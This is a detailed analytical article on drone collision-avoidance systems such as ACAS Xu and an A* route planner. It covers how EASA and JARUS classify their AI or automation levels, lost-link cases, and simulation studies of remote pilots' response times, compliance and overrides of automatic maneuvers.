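The table for ACAS Xu is too large for much of the computing hardware on aircraft. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen addressed this in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) by training neural networks on the table's data to reproduce the score it gives each advisory in a given situation.

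Small errors matter when two advisories have nearly equal costs. Suppose a weak left turn costs 10.0 and a weak right turn 10.2. A network that overestimates the first by 0.3 will recommend turning right, although its estimate is only 3 percent off. Julian and his colleagues therefore used an asymmetric training penalty, heavier for errors that could make the wrong advisory look best. They also split the table into smaller ones and trained a network for each, which shortened the computation in flight. The networks took about a thousandth of the table's storage space.

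Replacing the table with the network gives the drone an AI level, which would be 2A or 2B if a pilot is watching and 3B if there is no human. The drone still flies nearly the same maneuvers, and any pilot has the same chance to stop them, so the premise that similar drones get the same level is false.

The drones differ in that an engineer can look up any entry in the table but can't read a network's behavior from its weights in the same way. This affects how engineers verify the system, but not how much the pilot can do. The way designers obtain a table can also change its status. *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning, fills a table of values by trial and error. *Conflict Detection, Resolution, and Collision Avoidance for Decentralized UAV Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the result as interpretable because the policy is simple to represent. In principle, Q-learning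 and the ACAS X type of computation can produce the same numbers, but only Q-learning involves learning.

Mishra and Palanisamy would disagree that a conventional system can be highly autonomous, because they place learning-based methods at the core of autonomy and argue that hand-written rules cannot practically cover a changing environment. ACAS X is a counterexample, at least for collision avoidance, since it handles unpredictable intruders and imperfect sensors without any training. The 2026 survey names ACAS Xu and NASA's DAIDALUS software as notable examples of technology for decentralized control, where each aircraft is responsible for its own separation.

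The distinction also appears in European plans for air traffic control. The *Automation roadmap* from SESAR JU, the public-private partnership that coordinates European air traffic management research, says that simple tasks can reach high levels of automation without AI. It matches SESAR's automation levels to EASA's AI levels only for cases where AI provides the automation. This is the closest thing to a published mapping of the AI levels to conflict resolution, but it concerns controllers on the ground, not DAA systems on aircraft.

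The gap may narrow as EASA extends its guidance to symbolic AI, but a precomputed table would still be a borderline case.

### When the pilot loses the link

In the watched-maneuver design, the pilot can stop any turn by radio. If the radio link fails during an inspection, the drone keeps detecting and avoiding traffic with the same software, but nobody can override it until the link returns. During that time, it fits EASA's description of a non-supervised system.

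Designers have good reason to build drones this way. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS) is a group of experts from aviation authorities around the world. Its *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) treats automated DAA as necessary for handling lost communications without human intervention. JARUS also expects situations in which a human should intervene but can't because the decision must be made too fast. A pilot may therefore be unable to override the drone even when the communications link is working.

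The company still has to choose one fixed label. It can defend Level 2 if it treats a lost link as a failure rather than part of normal operation. A pilot takes part in the flight, whereas Level 3B has no end user. But Level 2 requires that the pilot can intervene, which is impossible while the link is down. Level 3A doesn't fit either, because a pilot who cannot send commands cannot act on an alert.

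That leaves 3B, which is also the level EASA's rules on full capability and doubtful cases give if read literally. This result is unattractive because a drone that lost its link for 30 seconds in an hour would have the same label as one that never had a pilot. Many ordinary drones with learned avoidance would be classified as 3B.

The level arguably depends on what the learned component may do during the outage. If it keeps choosing maneuvers, the function belongs in Level 3B, because the component has to work well enough when nobody can correct it. If the drone instead switches to a conventional avoidance system as soon as the link fails, the learned component never acts without the pilot being able to intervene, and the function can stay at Level 2. A company could therefore lower its AI level by adding a conventional backup, although the drone would be just as autonomous while the link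 was down.

EASA may not have had lost radio links in mind. In its Level 2 examples, an automatic landing and a virtual co-pilot, the human sits in the cockpit and needs no link to take over. Companies have to describe degraded modes in their concept of operations, but EASA explains these as cases in which the AI-based system "is not performing as expected". During a lost link, the AI may be performing as expected while the remote pilot cannot take over.

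### A learned detector with a conventional maneuver

Many DAA systems will probably combine neural networks with conventional software. A camera is light enough for a small drone, and neural networks are well suited to finding aircraft in images. The choice of maneuver can still come from a table or written rules. For example, a neural network could detect an intruder in camera images and pass its position to a conventional avoidance program, which then turns the drone without human approval.

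EASA's rules give different answers about the level of a detect-and-avoid function. One rule excludes tasks that the company assigns to subsystems without machine learning. That leaves only detection, which seems to be Level 1A. Under another rule, the company should classify the high-level task rather than split the system into small functions. The high-level task is avoiding traffic, which the drone does automatically, so the system would be Level 2 or 3, depending on the human's role.

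Level 0, which EASA has since added, doesn't apply because it covers only systems with no link to a decision, and the camera network's output leads straight to a maneuver. Level 1 is also a poor fit because the network isn't helping a person to see or decide anything. The company should therefore classify the whole chain as 2A or 2B if a pilot is watching, 3A if a supervisor relies on alerts, and 3B if nobody oversees it.

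Reading the level as covering every step is also safer. If the network misses an aircraft, the conventional program can't avoid it, however well the program is written, and a false detection can send the drone off its path for no reason. But EASA's exclusion of conventional tasks allows a company to argue for 1A, so this reading is at best uncertain.

The safer reading also has the odd consequence that a drone can gain an AI level without any human losing authority. A fully automatic drone that detects traffic by radar and avoids it with a conventional table has no AI level, but it becomes Level 3B if the manufacturer replaces only the radar software with a learned detector.

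These cases are consistent with a weaker claim, that among systems with a learned component, a higher level generally means the human has less authority when the system is using its full capability. This is enough to put the five designs in order, but not to compare them with conventional systems or to determine who was in control during a particular flight.

### Describing each function separately

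JARUS holds that "systems aren't automated, rather functions are automated". It has its own six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, but allows each function of a drone to have a different level, and it warns that a single level for the whole system can oversimplify. Some functions, such as responsibility for the safety of the operation, may never become fully autonomous. *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023) sets out how to assess a function's level of automation. It covers the roles of the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service providers and regulator at each level, whereas EASA's table gives only the authority of the end user.

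Applied to the watched-maneuver drone, a description by function might look like this:

| Function | With a working link | During a lost link |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and track traffic | Drone, and the pilot sees the result | Drone alone |
| Choose a maneuver | Drone, and the pilot can replace it | Drone alone |
| Fly the maneuver | Drone, and the pilot can stop it | Drone alone |
| Decide whether to end the inspection | Pilot | Preset procedure |

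The table shows what changes when the link fails, and it would look the same if a conventional lookup table replaced the network. Someone would still have to decide how finely to divide the task, because JARUS distinguishes the higher-level DAA function from the lower-level function of detecting aircraft.

JARUS also uses summary labels. To organize airspace, it sorts aircraft into three groups: legacy for automation levels 0 to 2, machine-aided for 3 and 4, and automated for 5. An aircraft belongs in the automated group only if all the relevant functions, including remaining well clear, reach level 5. JARUS leaves open whether an aircraft at level 3 could enter airspace meant for levels 0 to 2, and whether it would have to "downgrade" its capabilities first. It also calls for systems and procedures that can respond to changes in an aircraft's automated capability during flight, which a permanent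 label can't reflect.

SESAR JU lets the level change with the situation. Its scheme is for air traffic controllers, whose role shifts as automation increases:

- At level 1, the controller makes every decision from an overview of the feasible options.
- At level 2, the automation works out the best solution, and the controller can improve it and has the final say.
- At level 3, the controller chooses which aircraft the automation will guide and can override it.
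- At level 4, the system runs by itself under supervision, and suggests a return to level 3 or lower when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for.

SESAR JU aims to reach level 4 for certain phases of flight by 2045. The scheme would describe a drone's changing situation better than a fixed label, but it assumes that a human is available to take over. When conditions get too difficult for the automation, authority returns to the controller. When the link is lost, authority instead passes from the pilot to the drone, because the pilot is out of reach.

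Handing authority back can also be difficult when people are available. JARUS, citing the International Civil Aviation Organization's global air traffic concept, notes that whoever accepts responsibility for separation accepts it for the whole agreed period. A drone operator could not assume that a controller would take the task back early. JARUS therefore wants managed traffic to have one clearly identifiable "separator" at all times, which may be a human, a machine or a combination.

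The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not use numbered AI levels. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. The agency wants to introduce AI gradually, starting where the risk is low, and to work within existing aviation requirements as far as possible. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and operate it. Under this approach, the ACAS Xu table and the neural network that imitates it would differ only in the evidence a company needs to show that each is safe. Neither would get a label that could be mistaken for a degree of autonomy, but the distinction between learned and learning AI doesn't describe the pilot's role either.

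### What EASA uses the label for

EASA partly anticipated this criticism by keeping its fixed label separate from scales of automation. The classification is meant "merely to provide a generic and consistent reference to all aviation domains" and to help determine how much assurance work a company has to do.

EASA has a good reason to assign an AI level to the network but not to the table. Aviation's methods for assuring conventional software trace each piece of code to a written requirement. EASA considers these methods unsuitable for learning processes, so it has added objectives for training data, generalization and robustness. A conventional table doesn't need those objectives, so its lack of a level doesn't indicate how independently the drone flies.

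The answer also explains why the label stays fixed in the lost-link case. Engineers have to prepare a component for the most demanding situation it will face, even if that situation lasts for 30 seconds in an hour. However, Issue 02 sets no objectives for a component labelled 3B, because its guidance stops at Level 2.

For a learned detector, the degree of reliance may be a better guide to the assurance needed than the end user's authority. EASA now writes that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". It also accepts that an AI tool used by an approved organization may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By the same logic, a camera network would need less assurance if radar always confirmed its detections than if it triggered maneuvers by itself. Radar confirmation would reduce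 false alarms, but it would help with missed aircraft only if the radar could also raise an alert on its own.

A company's obligations depend on more than the AI level. They also depend on the assurance level, which is a separate scale. EASA will not initially accept learned components at the two most demanding assurance levels, A and B, and accepts unsupervised learning only at level D. If a safety assessment puts a drone's collision avoidance at A or B, a learned component is ruled out even if it only advises the pilot.

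EASA's defense is weaker against readers who use the label to learn about human control, because EASA encourages that use. Its table has a column for the end user's authority, and in September it described the levels as "based on the relationship between the AI-based system and the human end user". SESAR JU likewise describes them as levels of human agency and oversight. A national authority that wants to know whether a pilot can stop a maneuver in practice would learn more from the concept of operations, which must state who does what, than from the label. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants, among other questions, whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations".

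## Guidance that the remote pilot decides on

When a system only advises, the remote pilot has to understand the advice, choose a maneuver and send it to the aircraft in time. If the advice comes from a learned component, the system is Level 1 and the pilot has full authority. Researchers have mostly used conventional systems such as TCAS and ACAS Xu to test whether people can fill this role, so the results are evidence about how pilots perform and don't show how a learned component would perform.

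Some of the researchers use the term AI more broadly. *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) classes ACAS Xu and a newer route planner as AI-based because both recommend actions found by optimization. It cites EASA's Roadmap and the AI Act for this classification. Neither system contains machine learning, so neither would get a level under Issue 02.

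### Response times and compliance

In a NASA simulation that Rorie describes in *An Interoperability Concept for Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Systems*, six military drone pilots and four commercial pilots flew an MQ-9, a large military drone, from a ground station using both DAA guidance and TCAS II. On average, they sent a maneuver 5.6 seconds after a warning alert and 3.6 seconds after a resolution advisory (RA). They complied with 225 of 235 RAs.

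How often the pilots lost well clear depended almost entirely on how the intruder flew. When it flew predictably and the pilots had the full sequence of alerts, they lost well clear in 2 of 320 encounters. When the researchers made it swerve toward the drone at the last moment, the pilots lost well clear in 304 of 315. The researchers designed those encounters to cause that loss so they could see what pilots did next.

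A later simulation tested an early version of ACAS Xu with 16 active-duty drone pilots. An ACAS Xu advisory can combine a turn with a climb or descent, and its target heading can change every five seconds. Pilots have the usual five seconds to respond to the first RA but only 2.5 for each later one. Smith, Rorie and colleagues describe in *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting* how the ground station entered the advised heading or altitude automatically, so the pilot only had to check it and click "Send".

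Rorie, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu*, found that these pilots could consistently meet the five-second requirement for first RAs, and that quick responses made losses of well clear less severe. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, report that the pilots took about 2.8 seconds on average to respond to an RA, though individual responses ranged from under 1 second to more than 10. Responses to remain-well-clear guidance took 17 seconds on average, including the conversation with the controller.

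Pilots followed vertical RAs 94 percent of the time, whether first or updated. They also followed 94 percent of first advisories to turn, but fewer than half from the fourth update onward. The pilots told Smith and colleagues that the aircraft was sometimes already turning when a new heading arrived, so they saw no need to enter it. They may often have been right, but a pilot who ignores half of the updates is no longer flying the maneuver the system computed.

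Several losses of well clear in the ACAS Xu simulation came from ordinary mistakes. One pilot turned back to the route too soon after avoiding an intruder, another chose a poor maneuver, and another spent too long talking to the controller.

### What a red symbol changed

The design of the alert can partly remedy the last of these mistakes. In *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance*, Monk, Fern and colleagues divided 15 pilots into three groups, each with a different alert for urgent conflicts. Each pilot flew four 45-minute scenarios, each with 15 scripted encounters, while also answering chat messages and changing radio frequencies. An encounter counted as urgent if the first alert came 25 seconds or less before the loss of well clear. In urgent encounters, pilots should maneuver first and tell the controller afterward.

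| Alert in an urgent conflict | Time to send the first maneuver | Pilot contacted the controller first | Lost well clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow caution only | 12.6 s | 76% | 47.1% |
| Caution symbol with a spoken "Maneuver Now" | 8.9 s | 42% | 40.8% |
| Red symbol with a spoken "Maneuver Now" | 8.1 s | 12% | 15.5% |

In the caution-only group, 39 of the 43 losses the pilot was responsible for happened because the pilot called the controller before turning. These pilots had been told to judge whether there was time to call, and they often judged wrongly. The spoken warning helped, but pilots said they could miss it while talking on the radio, and that all three spoken alerts begin with the same word, "Traffic".

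The gap between the second and third groups probably overstates the value of the red symbol. Half of the second group's losses came from ineffective maneuvers, and most of those came from one bad run each by two pilots, who kept trying to climb or descend in an aircraft that could do so at only 1,000 feet per minute. The effect on calls to the controller is more convincing, because the red symbol is a direct signal that there is no time to call.

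When the first alert came 35 seconds or more before the loss of well clear, the three displays made little difference. Each group had one loss of well clear for which a pilot was responsible.

In the ACAS Xu simulation, 88 percent of pilots preferred to have traffic and steering controls on one screen rather than two. On a five-point scale, they rated the combined screen 4.8 for helping them keep their distance from other aircraft, and the separate one 3.3. They also found the separate screen more mentally demanding and more frustrating. These are opinions, however, and five pilots considered a separate screen acceptable in some circumstances, such as when a single screen would be overloaded.

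### A model of the remote pilot

Simulations with people can cover only a limited number of encounters. To estimate collision risk, engineers simulate far larger sets on a computer, with a model in place of the pilot. For an airline pilot following an RA, the standard model is simple: wait five seconds, then accelerate to the advised vertical speed. A remote pilot also has to interpret bands, choose between turning and climbing, and perhaps consult a controller. The model that Stroeve and colleagues built for ACAS Xu therefore has 26 adjustable settings, or 40 when chance plays a part. Its main elements are:

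- Awareness: The modeled pilot knows the aircraft's state, its planned route and the current guidance, and works out the nearest permitted value on each side. If the bands rule out headings from 22.5 degrees left to 37.5 degrees right, and the pilot keeps a margin of 7.5 degrees, the limits are 30 degrees left and 45 degrees right.
- Decision: The pilot takes the nearer limit, here a left turn of 30 degrees. One setting makes the pilot favor a turn already under way, and others cap the size of the turn. The pilot adopts an RA as it stands.
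- Response mode: The pilot may follow advice to turn, advice to climb or descend, both, or neither. This is set separately for remain-well-clear guidance and for RAs.
- Delay: The first response includes time to prepare and time to act, while later ones include only time to act. A call to the controller adds to the delay, as do the radio link and the display.
- Strength: This is how sharply the aircraft turns or changes its vertical speed.

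The modeled pilot steers back toward the planned course as soon as the bands allow. The pilot is either quick or slow throughout each simulated encounter.

### How far the safety results move

Stroeve and his colleagues used the model to simulate 72 encounters between two drones that both had ACAS Xu and were on a collision course at 8,000 feet. They ran each encounter ten times with random sensor errors. The modeled pilots followed the chosen settings without lapses. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the drones lost well clear. The delays are for updated guidance, and the longer one includes ten seconds for a call to the controller.

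| Advice the pilots follow | Maneuvers they use | 4.5 s delay | 14.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and RAs | Turns, climbs and descents | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Guidance and RAs | Climbs and descents only | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| Guidance and RAs | Turns only | 11.8% | 19.9% |
| RAs only | Turns, climbs and descents | 69.4% | Not simulated |
| RAs only | Climbs and descents only | 73.9% | Not simulated |
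| RAs only | Turns only | 89.2% | Not simulated |

Among pilots who follow both kinds of advice, the rate varies by a factor of about 25, even though the avoidance software is the same. Pilots who wait for a resolution advisory (RA) usually lose well clear, as expected, because an RA is a last resort.

In runs without sensor errors, near mid-air collisions (NMACs) occurred only when pilots both followed the guidance slowly and ignored RAs. RAs therefore made up for slow decisions earlier in the encounter. They were less dependable in runs with sensor errors, where some pilots who only turned had NMACs even though they followed RAs promptly.

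A quicker response can prolong an encounter. In one simulated encounter, the drones' tracks differed by 45 degrees, with one climbing and the other descending. They got past each other with the longer delay, after flying about 3 extra nautical miles between them. With the shorter delay, each pilot turned away from a band, the band receded, the pilot turned back toward the planned course, and the band returned. The drones were still weaving side by side when the simulation ended, after about 9 extra nautical miles. Stroeve and his colleagues call this livelock, a computer science term for processes that keep reacting to each other without finishing their tasks. Random sensor errors broke the pattern in seven of ten runs.

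Real pilots would probably not keep this up for long, and a controller would step in. The model also ignores the right-of-way rules, which require only one of two converging drones to turn. The result is still a problem for ACAS Xu, because its guidance works well only if the pilot sometimes does something more sensible than follow the nearest edge of the band. Turning back too soon, as the pilot did in the NASA simulation, is the first step in a livelock.

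The spread in the table also casts doubt on safety figures based on one model of pilot behavior. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, criticizes validation studies for considering only limited variation in pilot performance. A manufacturer could report a loss rate of 1 percent or 20 percent for the same product, depending on how quickly its modeled pilots respond and whether they will climb.

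### Guidance that proposes a route

ACAS Xu's bands show which headings to avoid at the moment but don't account for where either aircraft is going. *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems* (Stroeve and Kroon, 2025) proposes a system that uses both aircraft's planned routes and gives the pilot a complete path around the intruder and on to the destination. The system is named after A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method of finding the shortest path through a network.

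The planner divides the flight into ten-second steps. At each step the aircraft can go straight on or turn 20 degrees to either side, so the possible paths branch out like a tree. For each point *n* the planner computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g is the number of steps taken to reach the point plus a penalty for risk of conflict, and h is the minimum number of steps left, measured in a straight line to the destination. The penalty grows as the two aircraft's predicted positions get closer, allowing for uncertainty in both. Suppose a path to the left has g = 6 and h = 9, while a path to the right has g = 8 and h = 5. The totals are 15 and 13, so the planner explores the right-hand path first. It plans for one aircraft at a time while holding the other's route fixed, starting with the aircraft that should give way.

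In Stroeve and Kroon's simulations, the A* planner usually sent that aircraft behind the intruder. It started advising about 190 seconds before the closest approach, compared with about 100 seconds for ACAS Xu. Across all runs with sensor errors or varying pilot delays, pairs using ACAS Xu lost well clear about 25 percent of the time and flew 4.6 extra nautical miles on average, while pairs using A* never lost well clear and flew half a nautical mile extra. When only one drone had ACAS Xu and its sensors were imperfect, lengthening the pilot's delay from 4 to 12 seconds raised the rate of losing well clear from 29 to 51 percent. With A*, the longer delay did not change the rate.

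The comparison favors A* in several ways, though. The simulated pilots could only turn, and they ignored RAs, so the test left out ACAS Xu's vertical guidance, which had worked better in the 2024 simulations. The researchers also assumed that the aircraft exchanged their positions and planned routes instantly. A glider without a transponder would share neither, but ACAS Xu can respond to one that its radar detects.

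### What nine remote pilots thought of the two systems

Nine professional remote pilots, with 30 to 2,000 hours of drone flying, judged both kinds of guidance in the 2026 study by Uppsala University and NLR, the Dutch aerospace research center where Stroeve works. In online sessions of 70 to 90 minutes, they watched videos of a traffic display during two encounters, one with tracks 90 degrees apart and the other 45. Each pilot saw both systems, in random order. The pilots couldn't steer, and a modeled pilot responded to the guidance within one second.

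Eight of the nine (89 percent) preferred the A* route, and the ninth had no preference. They rated the route guidance higher for competence and trust, and lower for perceived risk, but the evidence for these three results is uneven:

- Competence: The difference was clear (p = 0.011), and every pilot who scored the two systems differently favored A*.
- Trust: A* scored higher (p = 0.033), but the study was too small to measure a difference of this size reliably. Opinions of ACAS Xu were divided, and some pilots considered it safe and reliable.
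- Perceived risk: The difference was borderline (p = 0.049) and also smaller than the study could reliably detect. The order of the videos seemed to matter too, since pilots who saw ACAS Xu first rated it as less risky than those who had already seen A*.

The pilots' comments help explain the preference. Most found it clear how each system arrived at its guidance. But they often couldn't tell how the ACAS Xu bands would get the drone safely past the intruder, especially in the 45-degree encounter, where the drone ended up flying alongside it. They also found the constantly changing bands distracting. They liked seeing the planned path and the closest distance to the intruder on the A* display.

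Some of the criticism of ACAS Xu actually concerned the modeled pilot, who always turned toward the nearest edge of the band. Several participants would have turned right, across the wider part of the band, to pass behind the intruder, which ACAS Xu would have allowed. Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of interaction may have hurt ACAS Xu more than A*, and that ACAS Xu might do better in other encounters. Although the pilots preferred A*, they didn't understand the traffic measurably better with it. They picked the diagram that matched the two flight paths 78 percent of the time with ACAS Xu and 81 percent with A*.

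The route leaves the pilot less to decide, which is why the researchers place A* at level 2 on SESAR's scale and ACAS Xu at level 1. EASA would presumably put a learned version of either at Level 1B. The pilots' ratings suggest that giving up some choice can make guidance easier to understand, and a pilot who understands a plan is better able to reject it. But all the A* videos showed routes that worked, so the study measured trust only in correct guidance. It can't show whether pilots would notice a bad route or accept it because the earlier ones had been good.

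### How much control the pilot has

In NASA's simulations of drone ground stations, the aircraft made no avoidance maneuver until the pilot sent a command. If control means that the aircraft doesn't maneuver without the pilot's consent, these pilots had full control, including those who lost well clear while waiting for an air traffic controller to answer. EASA similarly defines authority by who may decide, so a pilot who decides late still has it.

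People usually also expect a human in control to be able to prevent a bad outcome. The three groups of pilots in the study by Monk and colleagues had the same authority, but their rates of lost well clear in urgent conflicts ranged from 16 to 47 percent. When the guidance came early, almost all the pilots could use their authority effectively, whichever display they had. A company therefore has a better case for claiming meaningful pilot control if its sensors give at least half a minute's warning than if it relies on the label alone.

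The claim that the pilot decides is hardest to defend for RAs. When the ground station has already entered the maneuver and the pilot clicks "Send" within three seconds, the pilot is mostly confirming it. But pilots did sometimes refuse. In Rorie's simulation with TCAS II, they disobeyed ten RAs, maneuvering in the opposite direction in six cases and only turning in three. The most common reason was apparently that the pilot knew of another aircraft in the direction of the RA, which TCAS couldn't detect because it had no transponder. In Smith et al. (2023), helicopter pilots in a simulator for an electric air taxi most often departed from an RA when it told them to descend and they judged that they were too close to the ground.

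A pilot who has information that the system lacks can make a better decision than the system, even in a few seconds. But TCAS coordinates the maneuvers of both aircraft, so a pilot who does the opposite of an RA may fly into the other's path, as happened at Überlingen. Turning while following the vertical RA is safer, and many of the pilots avoided the second aircraft this way.

Pilots in the ACAS Xu simulation rated automatic execution of resolution advisories 2.5 out of 5 on average. Most objected to full automation because the aircraft might do something undesirable, though some would have accepted it if the pilot approved the maneuver first.

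The measured response times are probably shorter than those of pilots on real flights. Rorie warns that the pilots in the TCAS II simulation had no other tasks or background traffic, and met a conflict about every four minutes. A remote pilot on a long survey flight may not have seen a serious alert for months, and would first have to realize that the alert was real.

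## Automatic maneuvers that a pilot can override

With automatic execution, the aircraft flies the resolution advisory (RA) without waiting for the pilot, who watches and steps in if something looks wrong. RTCA's committee for unmanned aircraft, SC-228, defines automated collision avoidance as a system's reaction to an RA without input from the pilot. *Automated Collision Avoidance (ACA) and Automated Return to Course (ARTC)* (Scheff, 2018) uses this definition in a review of requirements for NASA.

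The definition covers only resolution advisories (RAs). RTCA's detect-and-avoid standard assumes that a pilot always responds manually to remain-well-clear guidance, but manufacturers may automate the response to RAs. The pilot therefore gets the first chance to avoid the traffic, and the automation acts if that fails.

### From advisory to handback

Scheff searched more than 100 regulations, standards and research papers and broke the task into functions. Combined with the ground station that NASA tested in 2019, they give this sequence:

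1. Arming: The automation is on but idle, and the display shows it as "Enabled".
2. Trigger: TCAS or ACAS X issues an RA.
3. Notice: The ground station tells the pilot which maneuver the aircraft will fly and, "if appropriate", leaves time to intervene.
4. Maneuver: The automation sends commands to the flight controls. The display changes to "Engaged", and the pilot can follow the maneuver.
5. Clear of conflict: The avoidance system declares the encounter over.
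6. Return to course: The automation works out a way back to the old course or a newly assigned one, tells the pilot, again leaves time to intervene if appropriate, and flies it.
7. Handback: The pilot learns that the return is complete and takes up normal control again.

The words "if appropriate" matter because a pause for the pilot's veto would use up the seconds that automation is supposed to save. NASA's two experiments had no such pause, so the pilots could only stop a maneuver after it had begun.

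The return is harder to automate than the avoidance. An RA gives the software the maneuver to fly, but ACAS X doesn't indicate whether the way back is free of traffic. Scheff found very few companies working on automatic return in 2018. The developers Scheff interviewed complained that they had too few performance requirements to build to, and one described the field as "the wild west".

### Two simulations

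Rorie, Sadler and colleagues (2019), in *ACAS Xu Engineering Analysis Results*, tested automatic avoidance and return with five active-duty drone pilots at a ground station. Each pilot flew four 45-minute trials:

- Manual avoidance and manual return
- Automatic avoidance and manual return
- Automatic avoidance and automatic return
- The same, with a spoken "Executing" or "Returning" when the automation took over

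Every trial had eight RAs and two aircraft that posed no threat. The RAs called for a turn, a climb or descent, or both, and sometimes the second part came eight seconds after the first. The researchers scripted the RAs instead of running ACAS Xu, so the experiment tested the pilots and the display but not the avoidance logic. The pilots had no other tasks and no background traffic, and a researcher in another room played the air traffic controller.

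In *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR* (2023), Smith, Rorie and colleagues ran the actual software for ACAS Xr, the helicopter version of ACAS X. Twelve helicopter pilots sat in the simulated cockpit of an electric air taxi flying at 120 knots. Each pilot had ten encounters with manual resolution advisories (RAs) and ten with automatic RAs and an automatic return. In both sets, the pilots had to ignore the earlier guidance so that an RA would occur. In a third set of ten, they responded to the earlier guidance manually.

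The air taxi pilots could override the automation by moving the control stick and switch it back on with a button. The simulation placed them on board, with no radio link between the stick and the aircraft, so the results apply only partly to remote pilots.

### How much time automation saves

The 2019 results break each encounter into stages. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Stage | Manual | Automatic avoidance | Automatic avoidance and return | Same, with spoken notice |
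|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot responds to the RA | 6.1 | None | None | None |
| Aircraft follows the RA | 45.5 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 46.7 |
| Pilot arranges the return with the controller | 4.1 | 8.7 | None | None |
| Total | 55.8 | 55.8 | 47.6 | 46.7 |

Automatic avoidance removed the six seconds that pilots took to respond, which is the part that matters for avoiding a collision. Pilots then took longer to arrange the return, perhaps because they were less alert to the end of a maneuver they weren't flying, so the whole encounter was no shorter. The total time fell only when the return was automatic.

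In the air taxi, automation saved only about a second. Pilots using a stick began their maneuver an average of 2 seconds after an RA, while the automation began within 1 second. Smith and colleagues had expected a larger gap. The drone pilots had to enter a new heading or vertical speed at a ground station, so much of the time automation saved them came from removing that step.

Automation could help more with advisories that combine a turn with a climb or descent. Of the 263 RAs in the manual and automatic sets, 67 percent called only for a turn, 18 percent only for a climb or descent, and 15 percent for both. When both instructions came at nearly the same time, the air taxi pilots started the turn after 1.5 seconds and the climb or descent about two seconds later. At the drone ground station, a separate group of five pilots with TCAS experience needed about nine seconds to send a combined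 maneuver. When the second instruction came later, they took 4 to 8 seconds to add it, although ACAS Xu allows 2.5 seconds.

The faster start made little difference to the outcome in the air taxi:

| Result | Manual RAs | Automatic RAs |
|---|---|---|
| Lost well clear | 65 of 120 | 68 of 120 |
| Severe loss of well clear | 1 | 1 |
| Near mid-air collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Average change of heading | 95° | 83° |
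| Average duration of a turn | 32 s | 37 s |
| Average change of altitude | 606 ft | 631 ft |
| Workload, from 6 (lowest) to 42 | 12.4 | 11.5 |

The number of losses of well clear was high because the design required pilots to wait for the resolution advisory (RA) before responding. When they could respond to the earlier guidance, they lost well clear in 9 of 120 encounters. The pilots turned faster than the automation, which kept to the standard 3 degrees per second. Their RAs ended sooner, but their aircraft turned further off course.

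### When pilots took over

The air taxi pilots disengaged the automatic avoidance in 8 of 120 encounters (7 percent), usually because a descent was taking them too close to the ground. This version of ACAS Xr had no terrain data, but the pilots could see the terrain through the simulator's windows, so they had good reason to override it. Of the 12 pilots, 11 reported having to contradict its vertical guidance because of terrain.

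Pilots went against a resolution advisory (RA) about equally often whether it was flown automatically (nine cases) or manually (eight). If pilots stop an automatic maneuver for the same reasons they would have refused to fly it themselves, automation mainly removes slow responses and does not change how often pilots deliberately refuse an RA.

On airliners, TCAS works as designed only if crews respond at once and correctly, according to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The guidance warns that some crews hesitate because of a controller's clearance or fear of FAA scrutiny. Pritchett (2014), in *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?*, describes pilot compliance as surprisingly low and examines a remedy called "Auto-RA", which connects TCAS to the autopilot. If the autopilot is on when TCAS issues a corrective resolution advisory (RA), one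 that requires a change in the aircraft's climb or descent, the autopilot flies it. The crew can end the maneuver by disconnecting the autopilot and flying by hand.

By 2016, airliners could have TCAS installations that let the autopilot follow resolution advisories (RAs). A flight simulator study, *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016), found that this improved compliance overall, but pilots disengaged the function in some situations where crews had historically failed to follow RAs by hand. After the RA, the autopilot switched to a default mode that might not suit a return to the altitude the controller had cleared.

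Going against an RA can be disastrous, as it was at Überlingen. The ground station in the 2019 experiment locked the RA maneuver so that pilots couldn't override it by accident. During an automatic climb, the pilot could still command a turn, but had to click "Disengage" before changing the climb. Four of the five pilots found this too cumbersome and wanted any new command to count as an override. Rorie and colleagues suggest letting the pilot enter any command but requiring confirmation if it contradicts the RA.

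### A failure without a warning

Once in each automated trial, the 2019 ground station showed the automation as "Engaged" but the aircraft did not maneuver. No alarm signaled the failure, so the pilot had to notice it, disengage the automation and enter the maneuver by hand.

| Average time after the RA | Manual | After the silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot first reacts | 2.2 s | 8.7 s |
| Pilot's command goes to the aircraft | 6.1 s | 14.9 s |

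Noticing the failure took an extra 6.5 seconds. The pilots then needed 6.2 seconds to get a command to the aircraft, compared with 3.9 seconds in manual flight. The extra step of disengaging probably explains much of that difference. ACAS X issues an RA about 30 seconds before the aircraft are closest, so half of that time had passed before the drone began to maneuver.

These pilots experienced three such failures in an afternoon's worth of flying, and by the second they knew the automation could fail. A pilot who had seen it work for years would probably take longer. All five wanted a clearer sign of failure, such as a flashing indicator or a spoken alert.

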